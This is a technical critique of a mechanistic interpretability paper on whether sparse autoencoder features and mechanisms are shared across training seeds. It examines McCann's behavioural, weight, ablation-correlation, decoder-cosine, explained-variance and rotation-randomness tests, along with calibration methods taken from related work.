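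Seed 0 scored 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ on 10 million samples, so it did not meet the threshold. For this score, McCann used the task's correct answers as the reference instead of seed 0, because comparing seed 0 with itself would have given zero.

The score averages three outputs: 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ for depth, 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ for validity and 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ for copying the bracket. McCann traces the depth error to an MLP that converts a continuous estimate into one of nine depths and splits its probability between two neighbouring depths when the estimate is near a boundary. *Features of SAEs are universal* attributes the error "exclusively" to the depth output, although the validity output also misses the threshold. The post also wrongly describes the score as a pass, since the score misses the post's own threshold.

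The result depends on the mix of test strings. On deep nests of a single bracket type surrounded by shallow, mixed brackets, seed 0 scored 1.68 × 10⁻⁵, a clear pass. It scored about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ on strings like those in training and on long strings. The same model would have passed overall if two-thirds of the test strings had been deep nests. The other four seeds in Cohort A scored worse overall than seed 0, from 1.81 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.40 × 10⁻⁴.

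### The parametric bar

McCann scores a pair by the largest mean squared error among its weight matrices:

$$\max_T\ \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T}\left(W_{T,i}-W^{\mathrm{ref}}_{T,i}\right)^2$$

where $n_T$ is the number of entries in matrix $T$. If every entry of one matrix is off by 0.01 and every entry of another by 0.05, the averages are 0.0001 and 0.0025, and the pair fails because of the second matrix. Taking the largest average prevents a badly matched matrix from hiding among good ones.

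The test can still miss a single badly matched weight. The bracket model's MLP matrices have 64 × 256 = 16,384 entries. If one entry is off by 4 and all the others match exactly, the average squared difference is 16/16,384, or just under 0.001, and the matrix passes. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes this threshold as a limit on the largest difference in any single entry, which would catch the bad weight, but the scores in the paper are averages over matrices.

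Seed 0 scores exactly 0 here, because the reference is seed 0.

### The causal and predictive bars

The remaining thresholds apply to what each part of the network does. They should detect mismatches like the one between the two XOR networks in the first section, which produce the same outputs but respond differently to ablation.

McCann predicts the effect of ablating each component, measures the actual effect, and computes Pearson's correlation between the predictions $p_i$ and the measurements $m_i$:

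$$r=\frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

For three components with predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3 and measured effects of 1, 2 and 6, r is 0.94 and the model fails. If the measured effects are 2, 4 and 6, r is 1, even though every effect is twice as large as predicted. Correlation ignores scale, so a model can pass even if it depends on all its components much more heavily than the reference does.

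The causal bar is defined by fixing a single connection between components, and the predictive bar by ablating a whole component. When comparing seeds, however, McCann ablates whole components for both, so the two bars use the same measurement.

### Why attribution patching failed

McCann first planned to predict the effects with attribution patching. This method uses the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in a component's output, and assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the ablated value:

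$$\hat\Delta=\nabla L(a)\cdot(\bar a-a)$$

Here $a$ is the component's normal output and $\bar a$ is its average. The method is fast because one backward pass gives estimates for every component.

The correlations between attribution patching's estimates and the measured effects were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585 on the five bracket models, and 0.05 on one Pythia-70m seed. Ablating each of the Pythia model's six layers raised the loss by 5.1 to 6.0 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), but attribution patching predicted rises of 0.01 to 0.37 nats.

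A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is (a − 3)², where a is the component's output, and ablation replaces a with its average, 0. If a is normally 2.9, ablation raises the loss by 8.99, but the gradient is −0.2, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.2 × −2.9 = 0.58. If a is normally 3.1, ablation again raises the loss by 8.99, but the predicted change is 0.2 × −3.1 = −0.62. Near the minimum, the gradient is small, and its sign depends on which side of the minimum the output falls.

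McCann attributes the failure to gradients that are small and noisy at the end of training. There is a gap in this explanation, because training pushes the gradient towards zero for the weights, not for the activations. But the gap can be filled. Write a component's output at token $i$ as $a_i=Wh_i$, where $W$ is its output matrix, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the total loss with respect to $a_i$. Then

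$$\sum_i g_i\cdot a_i=\left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial W},\,W\right\rangle\approx 0$$

because training ends where small changes to $W$ no longer reduce the loss. Apart from its sign, the left-hand side is the attribution-patching estimate for setting the component to zero. So after training, this estimate is near zero on the training data however important the component is. Replacing the output with its average adds the term $\bar a\cdot\sum_i g_i$, which also vanishes if the component has a trained bias. The bracket model has no biases, so some of that term may survive there. On a small batch, much of what remains is sampling noise, as McCann suggests.

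This argument only covers the training loss averaged over many tokens. Circuit researchers more often compare two matched prompts, such as a sentence and a copy with one name changed, and measure the change in a particular answer. For that setting, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a different explanation. With $\delta$ for the change in the activation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, they split the error into

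$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\text{a smaller remainder}$$

and find that the first term dominates. The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the component. It was between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

In the example with a = 2.9, the omitted term is ½ × 2 × 2.9² = 8.41, and adding it to the estimate of 0.58 gives the correct 8.99. Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the omitted term to the estimate, here 14.5, as a warning sign, since even a ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Their correction computes the omitted term, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. For large changes, they split the path into several steps. Using five steps reduced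 the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

The weakness was known well before McCann's paper. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with true patching effects and found an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). Its estimates were about twice as large as the true effects, while McCann's were far too small, so no single scaling factor would fix the method in general.

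### Integrated gradients and three empty passes

McCann replaced attribution patching with integrated gradients, which follow the gradient along the whole path from the normal output to the average:

$$\int_0^1 \nabla L\big(a+t(\bar a-a)\big)\cdot(\bar a-a)\,dt \;=\; L(\bar a)-L(a)$$

The right-hand side is the effect of the ablation. The equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, which researchers call the completeness axiom in this context. In the example with a = 2.9, the gradient falls steadily from −0.2 to −6 along the path. Its average is −3.1, and −3.1 × −2.9 = 8.99, the exact effect.

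With 32 points on the path, the correlation rose above 0.999 on every bracket model, because the prediction and the measurement are then two ways of calculating the same number. An untrained network or a decoy would also pass, as long as 32 points were enough to approximate the integral.

| Bar | Reference for seed 0 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | the task's correct answers | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | fails |
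| Parametric | seed 0's own weights | 0 | passes for any model |
| Causal | seed 0's own ablation effects, by integration | 0.9996 | passes for any model |
| Predictive | seed 0's own ablation effects, by integration | 0.9997 | passes for any model |

McCann calls the three passes trivial and warns readers not to treat them as evidence that the description of seed 0 is right. The only substantive test of seed 0 is the behavioural one, which the model failed. Even passing it would have shown only that the model solves the task, because the correct answers don't depend on how the model reaches them.

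Integrated gradients also take more compute than the ablation they are meant to predict, which removes the reason for predicting it. Ablating a component takes one forward pass per batch and measures the effect exactly, while integrating takes 32 forward and backward passes per component to estimate it. *Features of SAEs are universal* advises researchers to use integrated gradients when they check component importance on fully trained models, but for a model with ten components it would be simpler to ablate them.

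McCann reports knowing of no earlier systematic use of integrated gradients to verify component importance at both scales. The claim is narrow because others already used the technique to improve patching estimates. *SAGE* (2024) describes averaging gradients at several activations between the normal and the replaced one, which is close to McCann's procedure. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) used a variant in all its circuit experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) recommend this variant for the same basic reason as McCann, which is that a gradient near zero can hide a large effect.

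Unlike McCann's procedure, the variant moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to another and collects each component's gradient along the way. Every component changes at once, so completeness doesn't force an individual component's score to equal its patching effect, and comparing the two is a real test. McCann's procedure moves one component and holds the others at their normal values, exactly as the ablation does.

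### Scores between seeds

The comparison between seeds is more informative because it can fail. For each of seeds 1 to 4, McCann aligns the network with seed 0, uses seed 0's component effects as predictions, and measures the effects in that network.

| Pair | Behavioural (KL) | Parametric (largest error) | Causal (r) | Predictive (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 5.28 × 10⁻⁵, pass | 0.279, fail | 0.694, fail | 0.694, fail |
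| 0 and 2 | 1.90 × 10⁻⁴, fail | 0.280, fail | 0.541, fail | 0.541, fail |
| 0 and 3 | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵, pass | 0.298, fail | 0.631, fail | 0.631, fail |
| 0 and 4 | 2.35 × 10⁻⁵, pass | 0.264, fail | 0.524, fail | 0.524, fail |

The last two columns show the same measurement, as McCann states, so the table contains three distinct tests. The trained models mostly pass one of them and always fail the other two.

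The behavioural threshold is much easier to meet in this table because the reference is seed 0, another imperfect model. As the earlier scores show, none of these models meets the same threshold when the reference is the correct answers. Suppose seed 0 gives the correct depth a probability of 0.9998 and its neighbour 0.0002, while another seed gives 0.9997 and 0.0003. Both fail against the correct answer, with scores of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, but the second seed scores 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ against seed 0 and passes comfortably.

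Shared input and output weights don't seem to cause the agreement. In Cohort B, where the seeds share no weights, three of the four pairs also pass the behavioural bar, and the fourth scores 1.67 × 10⁻⁴.

The weight errors are weak evidence because they depend on an alignment search that may have missed a better match. The correlations depend on that search only for the order of the heads, which pairs each head in one seed with a head in the other. Aligning a model changes its coordinates but not its function, so ablating a given head raises the loss by the same amount before and after any rotation.

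A rotation of the residual stream cannot lower these correlations, so it cannot explain all the failures between seeds, contrary to McCann's argument. Either the seeds depend on their components to different degrees, or the search paired some heads wrongly.

### One large component can decide the correlation

In seed 0, the losses from ablating single heads run from 0 to 23. The largest belongs to the first-layer head that averages brackets to track depth. Pearson's correlation is very sensitive to a value that far from the rest. Here are invented effects for ten components, the same number that McCann compares:

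| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 23 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Measured | 23 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The predictions for components 2 to 10 are exactly backwards, with a correlation of −1. Including component 1 raises the correlation to 0.997, which passes the threshold. A researcher could report this as a near-perfect match in mechanism, even though the two models match only on which component matters most.

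Two simple checks would expose the problem. One is to remove component 1 and recompute the correlation, which takes no new experiments. The other is to replace the effects with their ranks, which gives a correlation of −0.45. However, the ranking of components that do almost nothing is mostly noise, and two of seed 0's heads have ablation losses below 10⁻⁴.

McCann's pairs failed even though a single matching component could have been enough for them to pass. The seeds may differ a great deal, but one wrongly paired head might also explain the failure. In an invented example, three of ten components have an effect of 20 and the rest have none. If two of the three line up and the researcher pairs the third with a head that has no effect, the correlation is 0.52, about the same as McCann's lowest score. A researcher could check for this in the real models by computing the correlation for all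 576 head orderings, which would take seconds because the effects are already measured. Picking the best of 576 would make a pass more likely, so the researcher would need to do the same for a decoy.

The correlation test can also be too strict when the effects are all similar. On Pythia-70m, the integrated gradients differ from the measured effects by at most 0.25 nats, less than 5% of the corresponding effect, and by completeness they would agree exactly with enough integration points. Because the six effects span less than one nat, these small errors reduce the correlation to 0.98, which would fall below the 0.99 threshold. On the bracket model, where the effects are far more spread out, 32 points give a correlation above 0.999. A fixed threshold therefore requires different levels of accuracy for different models.

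A better statistic would still not measure how components work together. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that accurate estimates of individual effects don't imply that a circuit is faithful when a researcher intervenes on its parts jointly. If two heads carry the same signal, ablating either one alone may have no effect, while ablating both breaks the model. This could matter for the bracket model, where McCann labels two first-layer heads as weaker duplicates of the depth and bracket-type signals.

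### Agreement on samples and proof over a region

All of these scores come from samples. Ten million strings is a large test, but there are about 10⁴⁸ possible bracket strings of length 62 alone. A low average on a sample doesn't rule out complete disagreement on inputs outside it.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues treat an explanation as a program and test each step separately. They translate the network's state into the program's symbols, run one step of the program, and count how often the result matches the translation of the network's next state. A step passes if it matches with probability at least 1 − ε. If 10,000 random inputs produce no mismatch, a researcher can be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below about 3 in 10,000. They also test longer runs of steps, since small errors can accumulate. Unlike a correlation of ablation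 losses, this method examines internal states, but its guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, not to inputs chosen deliberately to trigger the rare failures.

The alternative is to prove a bound for every point in a region. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for language models and the interpretable networks that researchers substitute for parts of them. One kind is the SAE, and another is the transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and imitates its output through sparse features. For a set $\mathcal H_k$ of activations at layer $k$, they call the substitute δ-equivalent to the original if

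$$\|h-\mathrm{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty\le\delta \quad\text{or, for a transcoder,}\quad \|\mathrm{MLP}_k(h)-\mathrm{TC}_k(h)\|_\infty\le\delta$$

for every $h$ in $\mathcal H_k$. The norm is the largest error in any one coordinate. A single bad activation in the region is enough to break the guarantee, no matter how good the average is.

For example, suppose an MLP computes ReLU(h) and its substitute computes 0.5h + 0.5, with h anywhere between −1 and 1. A researcher who samples only the two endpoints finds perfect agreement. At h = 0 the outputs are 0 and 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5. A verifier can prove that 0.5 is enough because ReLU(h) lies between 0.5h and 0.5h + 0.5 throughout the interval. ReLU(h) minus the substitute is therefore always between −0.5 and 0, which makes 0.5 the smallest valid δ.

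Ladner and Althoff apply the same reasoning to real layers. They replace words in a Wikipedia sentence with synonyms, or have a language model rephrase the sentence, then record the activations at a chosen word and draw a box around them. An attack searches the box for the point with the largest error, which gives a lower bound on the smallest valid δ. The verifier encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines, as in the example, and proves an upper bound. In a real layer, thousands of these enclosures each add some slack, so the two bounds rarely meet. On Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, the median lower and upper bounds for an SAE at layer 1 are 0.055 and 0.225 when one word changes, and 0.187 and 1.935 when a model rephrases the whole sentence.

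On GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved a δ below 1 for the SAE at layer 1 on a typical sentence. Perturbing the input changed the model's own residual stream by about the same amount. The gap grows in later layers and is generally larger for transcoders. The attacks also find larger errors in later layers, so loose proofs can't fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff consider the later layers arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

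They also tested boxes of fixed size at layer 6, with the original SAE and with a version that they retrained to keep its worst-case error small:

| Distance from the centre of the box to each side | Median proved δ, original SAE | Median proved δ, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.98 | 30.38 |
| 0.05 | 67.71 | 40.26 |
| 0.1 | 320.36 | 94.60 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

These are upper bounds, so the true errors may be much smaller. The figure of 51,200 partly reflects the search, which usually starts at 100 and doubles until a proof succeeds. Retraining lowered the bound for every box except the smallest, where the bound nearly tripled. On boxes drawn around paraphrases, retraining reduced the proved δ by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9, but the model lost some accuracy on the original sentences.

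Ladner and Althoff build the box at each layer from the paraphrases they ran, so the guarantee may not cover other paraphrases of the sentence, whose activations could fall outside the box. They hope to carry a set of inputs through the whole network and link the proofs from layer to layer, but their current boxes are too small for that, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. They set no threshold for δ and call a substitute faithful if δ is "sufficiently small".

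Ladner and Althoff compare a model with its substitute, not two trained models, but a researcher could adapt the method to McCann's seeds. The researcher would rotate seed 1's activations into seed 0's coordinates, run the matching MLP from each seed, and prove a bound δ on the difference between their outputs over a box of activations. Size shouldn't be an obstacle, since each of these MLPs has 256 neurons and the GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 features. The norm would need to be chosen carefully, because the largest coordinate of an error depends on the coordinate system. In 512 dimensions, an error that measures 1 in one model's coordinates could measure 0.04 in another's. A small δ would cover every string whose activations fall inside the box, but a large δ wouldn't establish that the seeds differ on real strings, because the box would also contain activations that no bracket string produces.

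## Similarity scores that unrelated networks can pass

Ablation tests compare what components do. Researchers also compare what two networks represent, often with a single score meant to be near 0 for unrelated networks and 1 for identical ones. Many of these scores are well above 0 even for unrelated networks, so a result of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score.

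### The best of many candidates

McCann's simplest score compares the decoder columns of two SAEs. A feature's decoder column is the direction the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. McCann trains a separate SAE on each seed, pairs each feature in one SAE with its best match in the other, and counts the feature as shared if the cosine between their columns is above 0.5. At the late sites of the bracket model, at least 98% of features pass and the average cosine is 0.89. In the intermediate layers of Pythia-70m, at least 99% pass, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, but only 62% pass at the last layer.

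Choosing the best match raises the score that a feature would get by chance. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its distribution is close to normal. The chance that it exceeds some value t is therefore at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among m candidates, the expected number above t is at most about $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$, which equals 1 when

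$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

The best of m random candidates should have a cosine near this value, or slightly below it, because the bound is loose.

| SAE | Candidates (m) | Dimensions (d) | Chance level from the formula | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, 8 features per dimension | 512 | 64 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Bracket model, 32 features per dimension | 2,048 | 64 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
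| Pythia-70m, 8 features per dimension | 4,096 | 512 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The threshold of 0.5 is far above chance for Pythia but close to it for the bracket model, so a fixed threshold is a much weaker test in a narrow model. Even so, with 512 random candidates in 64 dimensions, fewer than 1% of features would have a match above 0.5. Selecting the best match therefore can't alone explain a pass rate of 98%.

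The calculation assumes that features spread evenly over all the dimensions. Features confined to the same small subspace in both models would match better by chance. But 4,096 random candidates would produce an average best match of 0.91 only if that subspace had about nine dimensions, which seems far too few for a language model's features.

### Matching columns in mismatched coordinates

The Pythia matches are too close to fit McCann's theory that the coordinates of any two seeds differ by a random rotation. An SAE trained on rotated activations should learn rotated decoder columns. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost no similarity between a column and its original, so the best match should score about 0.16 rather than the observed 0.91.

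Elsewhere in the paper, McCann checks whether the fitted rotations are just reorderings of the coordinates by finding the permutation matrix nearest to each one. This means picking one entry from every row and column of the rotation so that their total is as large as possible. The reported distance of 29.6 implies that the chosen entries average 0.14, close to the 0.16 that the formula gives for the best of 512 candidates. McCann correctly attributes this result to the same selection effect, picking the best match in a random matrix. The decoder columns should behave similarly.

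McCann notes that the columns match even though the weights and ablation effects don't, and proposes that the decoders align but the encoder "reads from a rotated frame". This doesn't explain the mismatch, because the encoder and decoder of one SAE work in the same coordinates. If seed 2's activations are rotated relative to seed 1's, an SAE that reconstructs them must produce its output in the rotated coordinates too.

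One possible cause is that the SAEs started from the same initial weights. This is an inference from the numbers, since McCann's paper doesn't describe how the SAEs were initialised. If the training script resets its random number generator before each SAE, every SAE starts with the same columns. If training then turns each column by an angle θ, in directions unrelated between SAEs, the average cosine between two copies of a column is cos²θ. A cosine of 0.91 would require a turn of only about 17 degrees. Features that are never active would match even better, because they receive no gradient, so their columns don't move.

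An SAE can work well even if training barely changes its decoder columns. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with a "soft-frozen" version, whose decoder columns could change only slightly from their random starting values. When the SAEs' reconstructions replaced a language model's activations, the soft-frozen SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. This result makes shared initial weights a plausible explanation for the match, but doesn't show that McCann's SAEs had them.

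The explanation is easy to test with McCann's public code. If the SAEs share a starting point, feature 17 in one should usually match feature 17 in the other, whereas real shared features would have the same number only by chance. A researcher could also retrain one SAE from different initial weights and see whether the average cosine falls to about 0.16. The comparison is harder to interpret in the bracket model because Cohort A shares its output weights, which may hold some late-site directions in place.

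If the SAEs match because they started from the same initial weights, SAEs trained on two unrelated networks could match just as well. McCann's warning against relying on decoder cosine would still be right, but for a different reason. The high score would come from how the SAEs were trained, so it would not be evidence about the models.

### Reconstructing noise

Explained variance (EV) can be high even for random noise. On the bracket model, McCann's matched Gaussian noise scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as the rotated activations of other seeds. The noise matches the real activations only in mean and covariance (how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together). An EV threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept vectors that contain no information about any bracket string.

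The reason is clearest for a linear reconstruction, which multiplies the deviation from the average by a fixed matrix $M$. If the covariance is $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(I-M)\,\Sigma\,(I-M)^\top\right]}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

This formula depends on the data only through $\Sigma$, so real activations and matched noise get the same score. Suppose the activations have variances of 90, 8 and 2 along three perpendicular directions. A reconstruction that keeps the first two directions and discards the third has an EV of 0.98 on any data with those variances, including noise. An SAE is nonlinear because its ReLU switches features on and off, but the noise scores suggest that covariance accounts for most of its EV here.

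*Features of SAEs are universal* uses the noise baseline to emphasise how badly SAEs transfer without a rotation, since noise does better than another seed's raw activations. That use is fair, but McCann doesn't report the same baseline for Pythia.

Fitting a rotation can also make the activation covariances of two unrelated networks more alike. Suppose each network's activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the two networks' activations on each token are independent. In a finite sample, the chance covariance between the two large directions will typically be about 100 times the chance covariance between the two small ones. The Procrustes fit will usually line up the large directions (possibly with a reversed sign), and most of the variance will then lie along the same direction as in the activations the SAE was trained on.

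The missing control is an unrelated network put through the whole procedure. This could be an untrained transformer with the same architecture, or one trained on a different task. A researcher could run it on the same strings, fit a rotation to seed 0, and apply seed 0's SAE. A score of 0.98 between trained seeds would be weak evidence of shared features if the unrelated network scored 0.95, but fairly strong evidence if it scored 0.3. McCann's noise already has seed 0's covariance and needs no rotation, so it doesn't show how well the rotation works on an unrelated network.

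McCann's other comparison correlates the activity of each SAE feature across tokens. This test is much harder for noise to pass, because noise generated independently of the tokens would have a correlation near zero. The correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 between rotated Pythia seeds are therefore better evidence that something is shared than an EV of 0.99 is.

### A rotation that looks random

McCann's strongest claim about the rotations is that they follow the Haar distribution, meaning that every orientation is equally likely. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says this claim most needs scrutiny.

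The main evidence is a test on eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a rotation matrix lie on a circle of radius 1 in the complex plane, and their angles describe how far the matrix turns different planes. McCann used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the angles of 28,672 eigenvalues from 56 fitted Pythia rotations with those of 5,120 from random rotations. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of one sample and 35% of the other lie below some angle, the gap there is 0.05. The largest gap was 0.0027, with a p-value of about 1.000, and McCann concluded that the fitted rotations were indistinguishable from random ones.

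Unrelated networks would probably give the same result. Suppose a network's initial weights have no preferred direction, as with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, and training treats all directions alike. Then rotating the network's residual stream by a uniformly random rotation $Q$ gives another network that was just as likely to arise. If the best rotation onto seed 0 was $R$, the best rotation for the new network is $Q^\top R$. This is uniformly random whatever the two networks compute, because multiplying a fixed rotation by a uniformly random one gives a uniformly random rotation.

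The Pythia rotations show little sign that training pushes every seed towards the same axes, which could happen because common optimisers adjust each coordinate separately. But we should expect a random rotation whether two networks share all their features or none.

The p-value has a problem of its own. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other, so they are spaced much more evenly than independent points would be. They also come in mirrored pairs, so half of them add no information. For independent samples of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the average largest gap is about

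$$0.87\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

which is 0.013 for McCann's pooled samples, about five times the reported gap. For a single rotation with 512 eigenvalues, it is about 0.04, while McCann reports gaps of 0.007 to 0.010. Independent samples from the same distribution would give p-values spread between 0 and 1. Getting about 1.000 in all 56 cases is a sign that the test's assumption fails, and McCann's remedy of testing each rotation separately doesn't help, because the dependence is within each matrix. A valid version would generate many random rotations, compute the gap for each, and check whether the observed gaps are typical.

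Even a corrected version would miss many rotations that aren't random. For example, a cyclic shift moves every coordinate one place along and the last coordinate to the front. In 512 dimensions, its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle, so it would easily pass McCann's eigenvalue test. McCann's search for the nearest permutation would catch this example. But eigenvalues describe a rotation's angles and not the planes it turns, so the same shift in another fixed coordinate system has identical eigenvalues, and it usually isn't close to any permutation.

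McCann's other measure is the distance between the rotation and the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place. It depends only on the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

$$\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

The trace of a random rotation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it is easier to judge than the distance.

| Models | Reported distance | Distance if the trace is 0 | Implied trace |
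|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, Cohort A | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 | 6.8 to 19.8 |
| Bracket model, Cohort B | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 | 0.7 to 5.7 |
| Pythia-70m, middle 80% of fits | 31.94 to 32.03 | 32.00 | −1.0 to 1.9 |

The Pythia figures are roughly what random rotations would give, but the bracket model figures are not. McCann describes Cohort B as matching the random prediction to within 5%, yet its trace of 5.7 is almost six standard deviations from the average for random rotations. A likely reason is that every bracket model receives the same fixed, six-dimensional position signal. A rotation that left those six dimensions unchanged and was random in the others would have a trace of about 6. Cohort A departs further from randomness, as McCann acknowledges, because its models also share their input and output weights.

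A more useful test would be to check whether the rotations are consistent with one another. If three seeds differ only by rotations, rotating from seed 3 to seed 2 and then to seed 1 should give the same result as rotating directly from seed 3 to seed 1. Rotations fitted to unrelated networks would generally fail this test, except perhaps in a few directions with very large variance. McCann already has nine Pythia seeds, so the test would need no new models.

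### Width, depth and permutation calibration

High scores between unrelated networks also affect the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when one processes images and another text. Part of the evidence is that similarity scores rise with model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of this rise comes from two features of the measurements.

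The first is width, the number of coordinates in each activation vector. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' activations for the same $n$ inputs, with one row per input and the column averages subtracted. A common score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

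With infinitely many inputs, independent activations would score 0. With $n$ inputs, every entry of the covariance between the networks is slightly off zero by chance, and CKA adds up the squares of all these errors. Gröger and colleagues prove that, if each coordinate is uncorrelated with the others and has variance 1, the expected sum is

$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the two widths. For Gaussian noise with equal widths, CKA then comes to roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two sets of pure noise score about 0.11 at width 128, 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.89 at width 8,192. Real activations have most of their variance in fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. It should also be small in McCann's Pythia experiment, which has 65,536 tokens and only 512 dimensions.

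The mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) score largely avoids this problem. For each input, a researcher finds the k most similar inputs in each network and measures the fraction of neighbours the two lists share. The expected overlap between independent representations is k/(n − 1) whatever the networks' width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

The other distortion comes from depth. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

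$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the average and spread of the chance scores, and $C$ is a constant. This is the same effect as choosing the best SAE feature from a dictionary, with layers in place of features.

Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions by destroying the correspondence between the inputs and repeating the measurement:

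1. Choose a significance level α and a number of shuffles K. Their controlled experiments use α = 0.05 and K = 200.
2. Compute the score that will be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
3. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. A photograph of a dog might now be paired with a caption about a bridge.
4. Recompute the full score, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeat for each shuffle.
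5. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the original. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
6. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1.

The last step uses the formula

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the original score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible one, usually 1. If a pair of models scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. The p-value is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original, plus one, divided by K + 1.

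The search for the best-matching layers has to be repeated after each shuffle. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that deeper models still scored higher when each pair of layers was calibrated separately before taking the maximum. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the effect.

They then applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They regard it as weaker than the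 Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

Calibrating a similarity score against shuffled data is a weak test of whether two networks share a mechanism. Shuffling removes any relationship between the two networks' activations, and networks that receive the same inputs can easily score above that baseline. Even two untrained networks would probably pass, since both tend to give similar inputs similar activations. Two bracket models could have matching neighbours simply because both represent the current bracket, even if they calculate depth in different ways. A calibrated score above zero therefore rules out chance, but a researcher still needs a comparison with an unrelated network given the same inputs.

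The method would nevertheless improve McCann's EV test. A researcher could shuffle seed N's activations relative to seed 0's, refit the rotation, and apply seed 0's SAE again. Shuffling leaves each network's covariance unchanged, so the scores would measure how much EV the covariance and the fitting can produce together. If 95% of shuffles scored below 0.95, a real score of 0.98 would become 0.6 after calibration. Tokens within a string depend on each other, so the researcher should shuffle whole strings of equal length. Gröger and colleagues warn more generally about grouped samples.

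This kind of shuffling can't calibrate decoder cosine, because decoder cosine compares SAE weights and uses no inputs. Randomly rotating one decoder before matching would estimate the chance level, but it would also destroy any similarity due to shared initial weights. To detect that similarity, a researcher would have to train an SAE on an unrelated network from the same initial weights.

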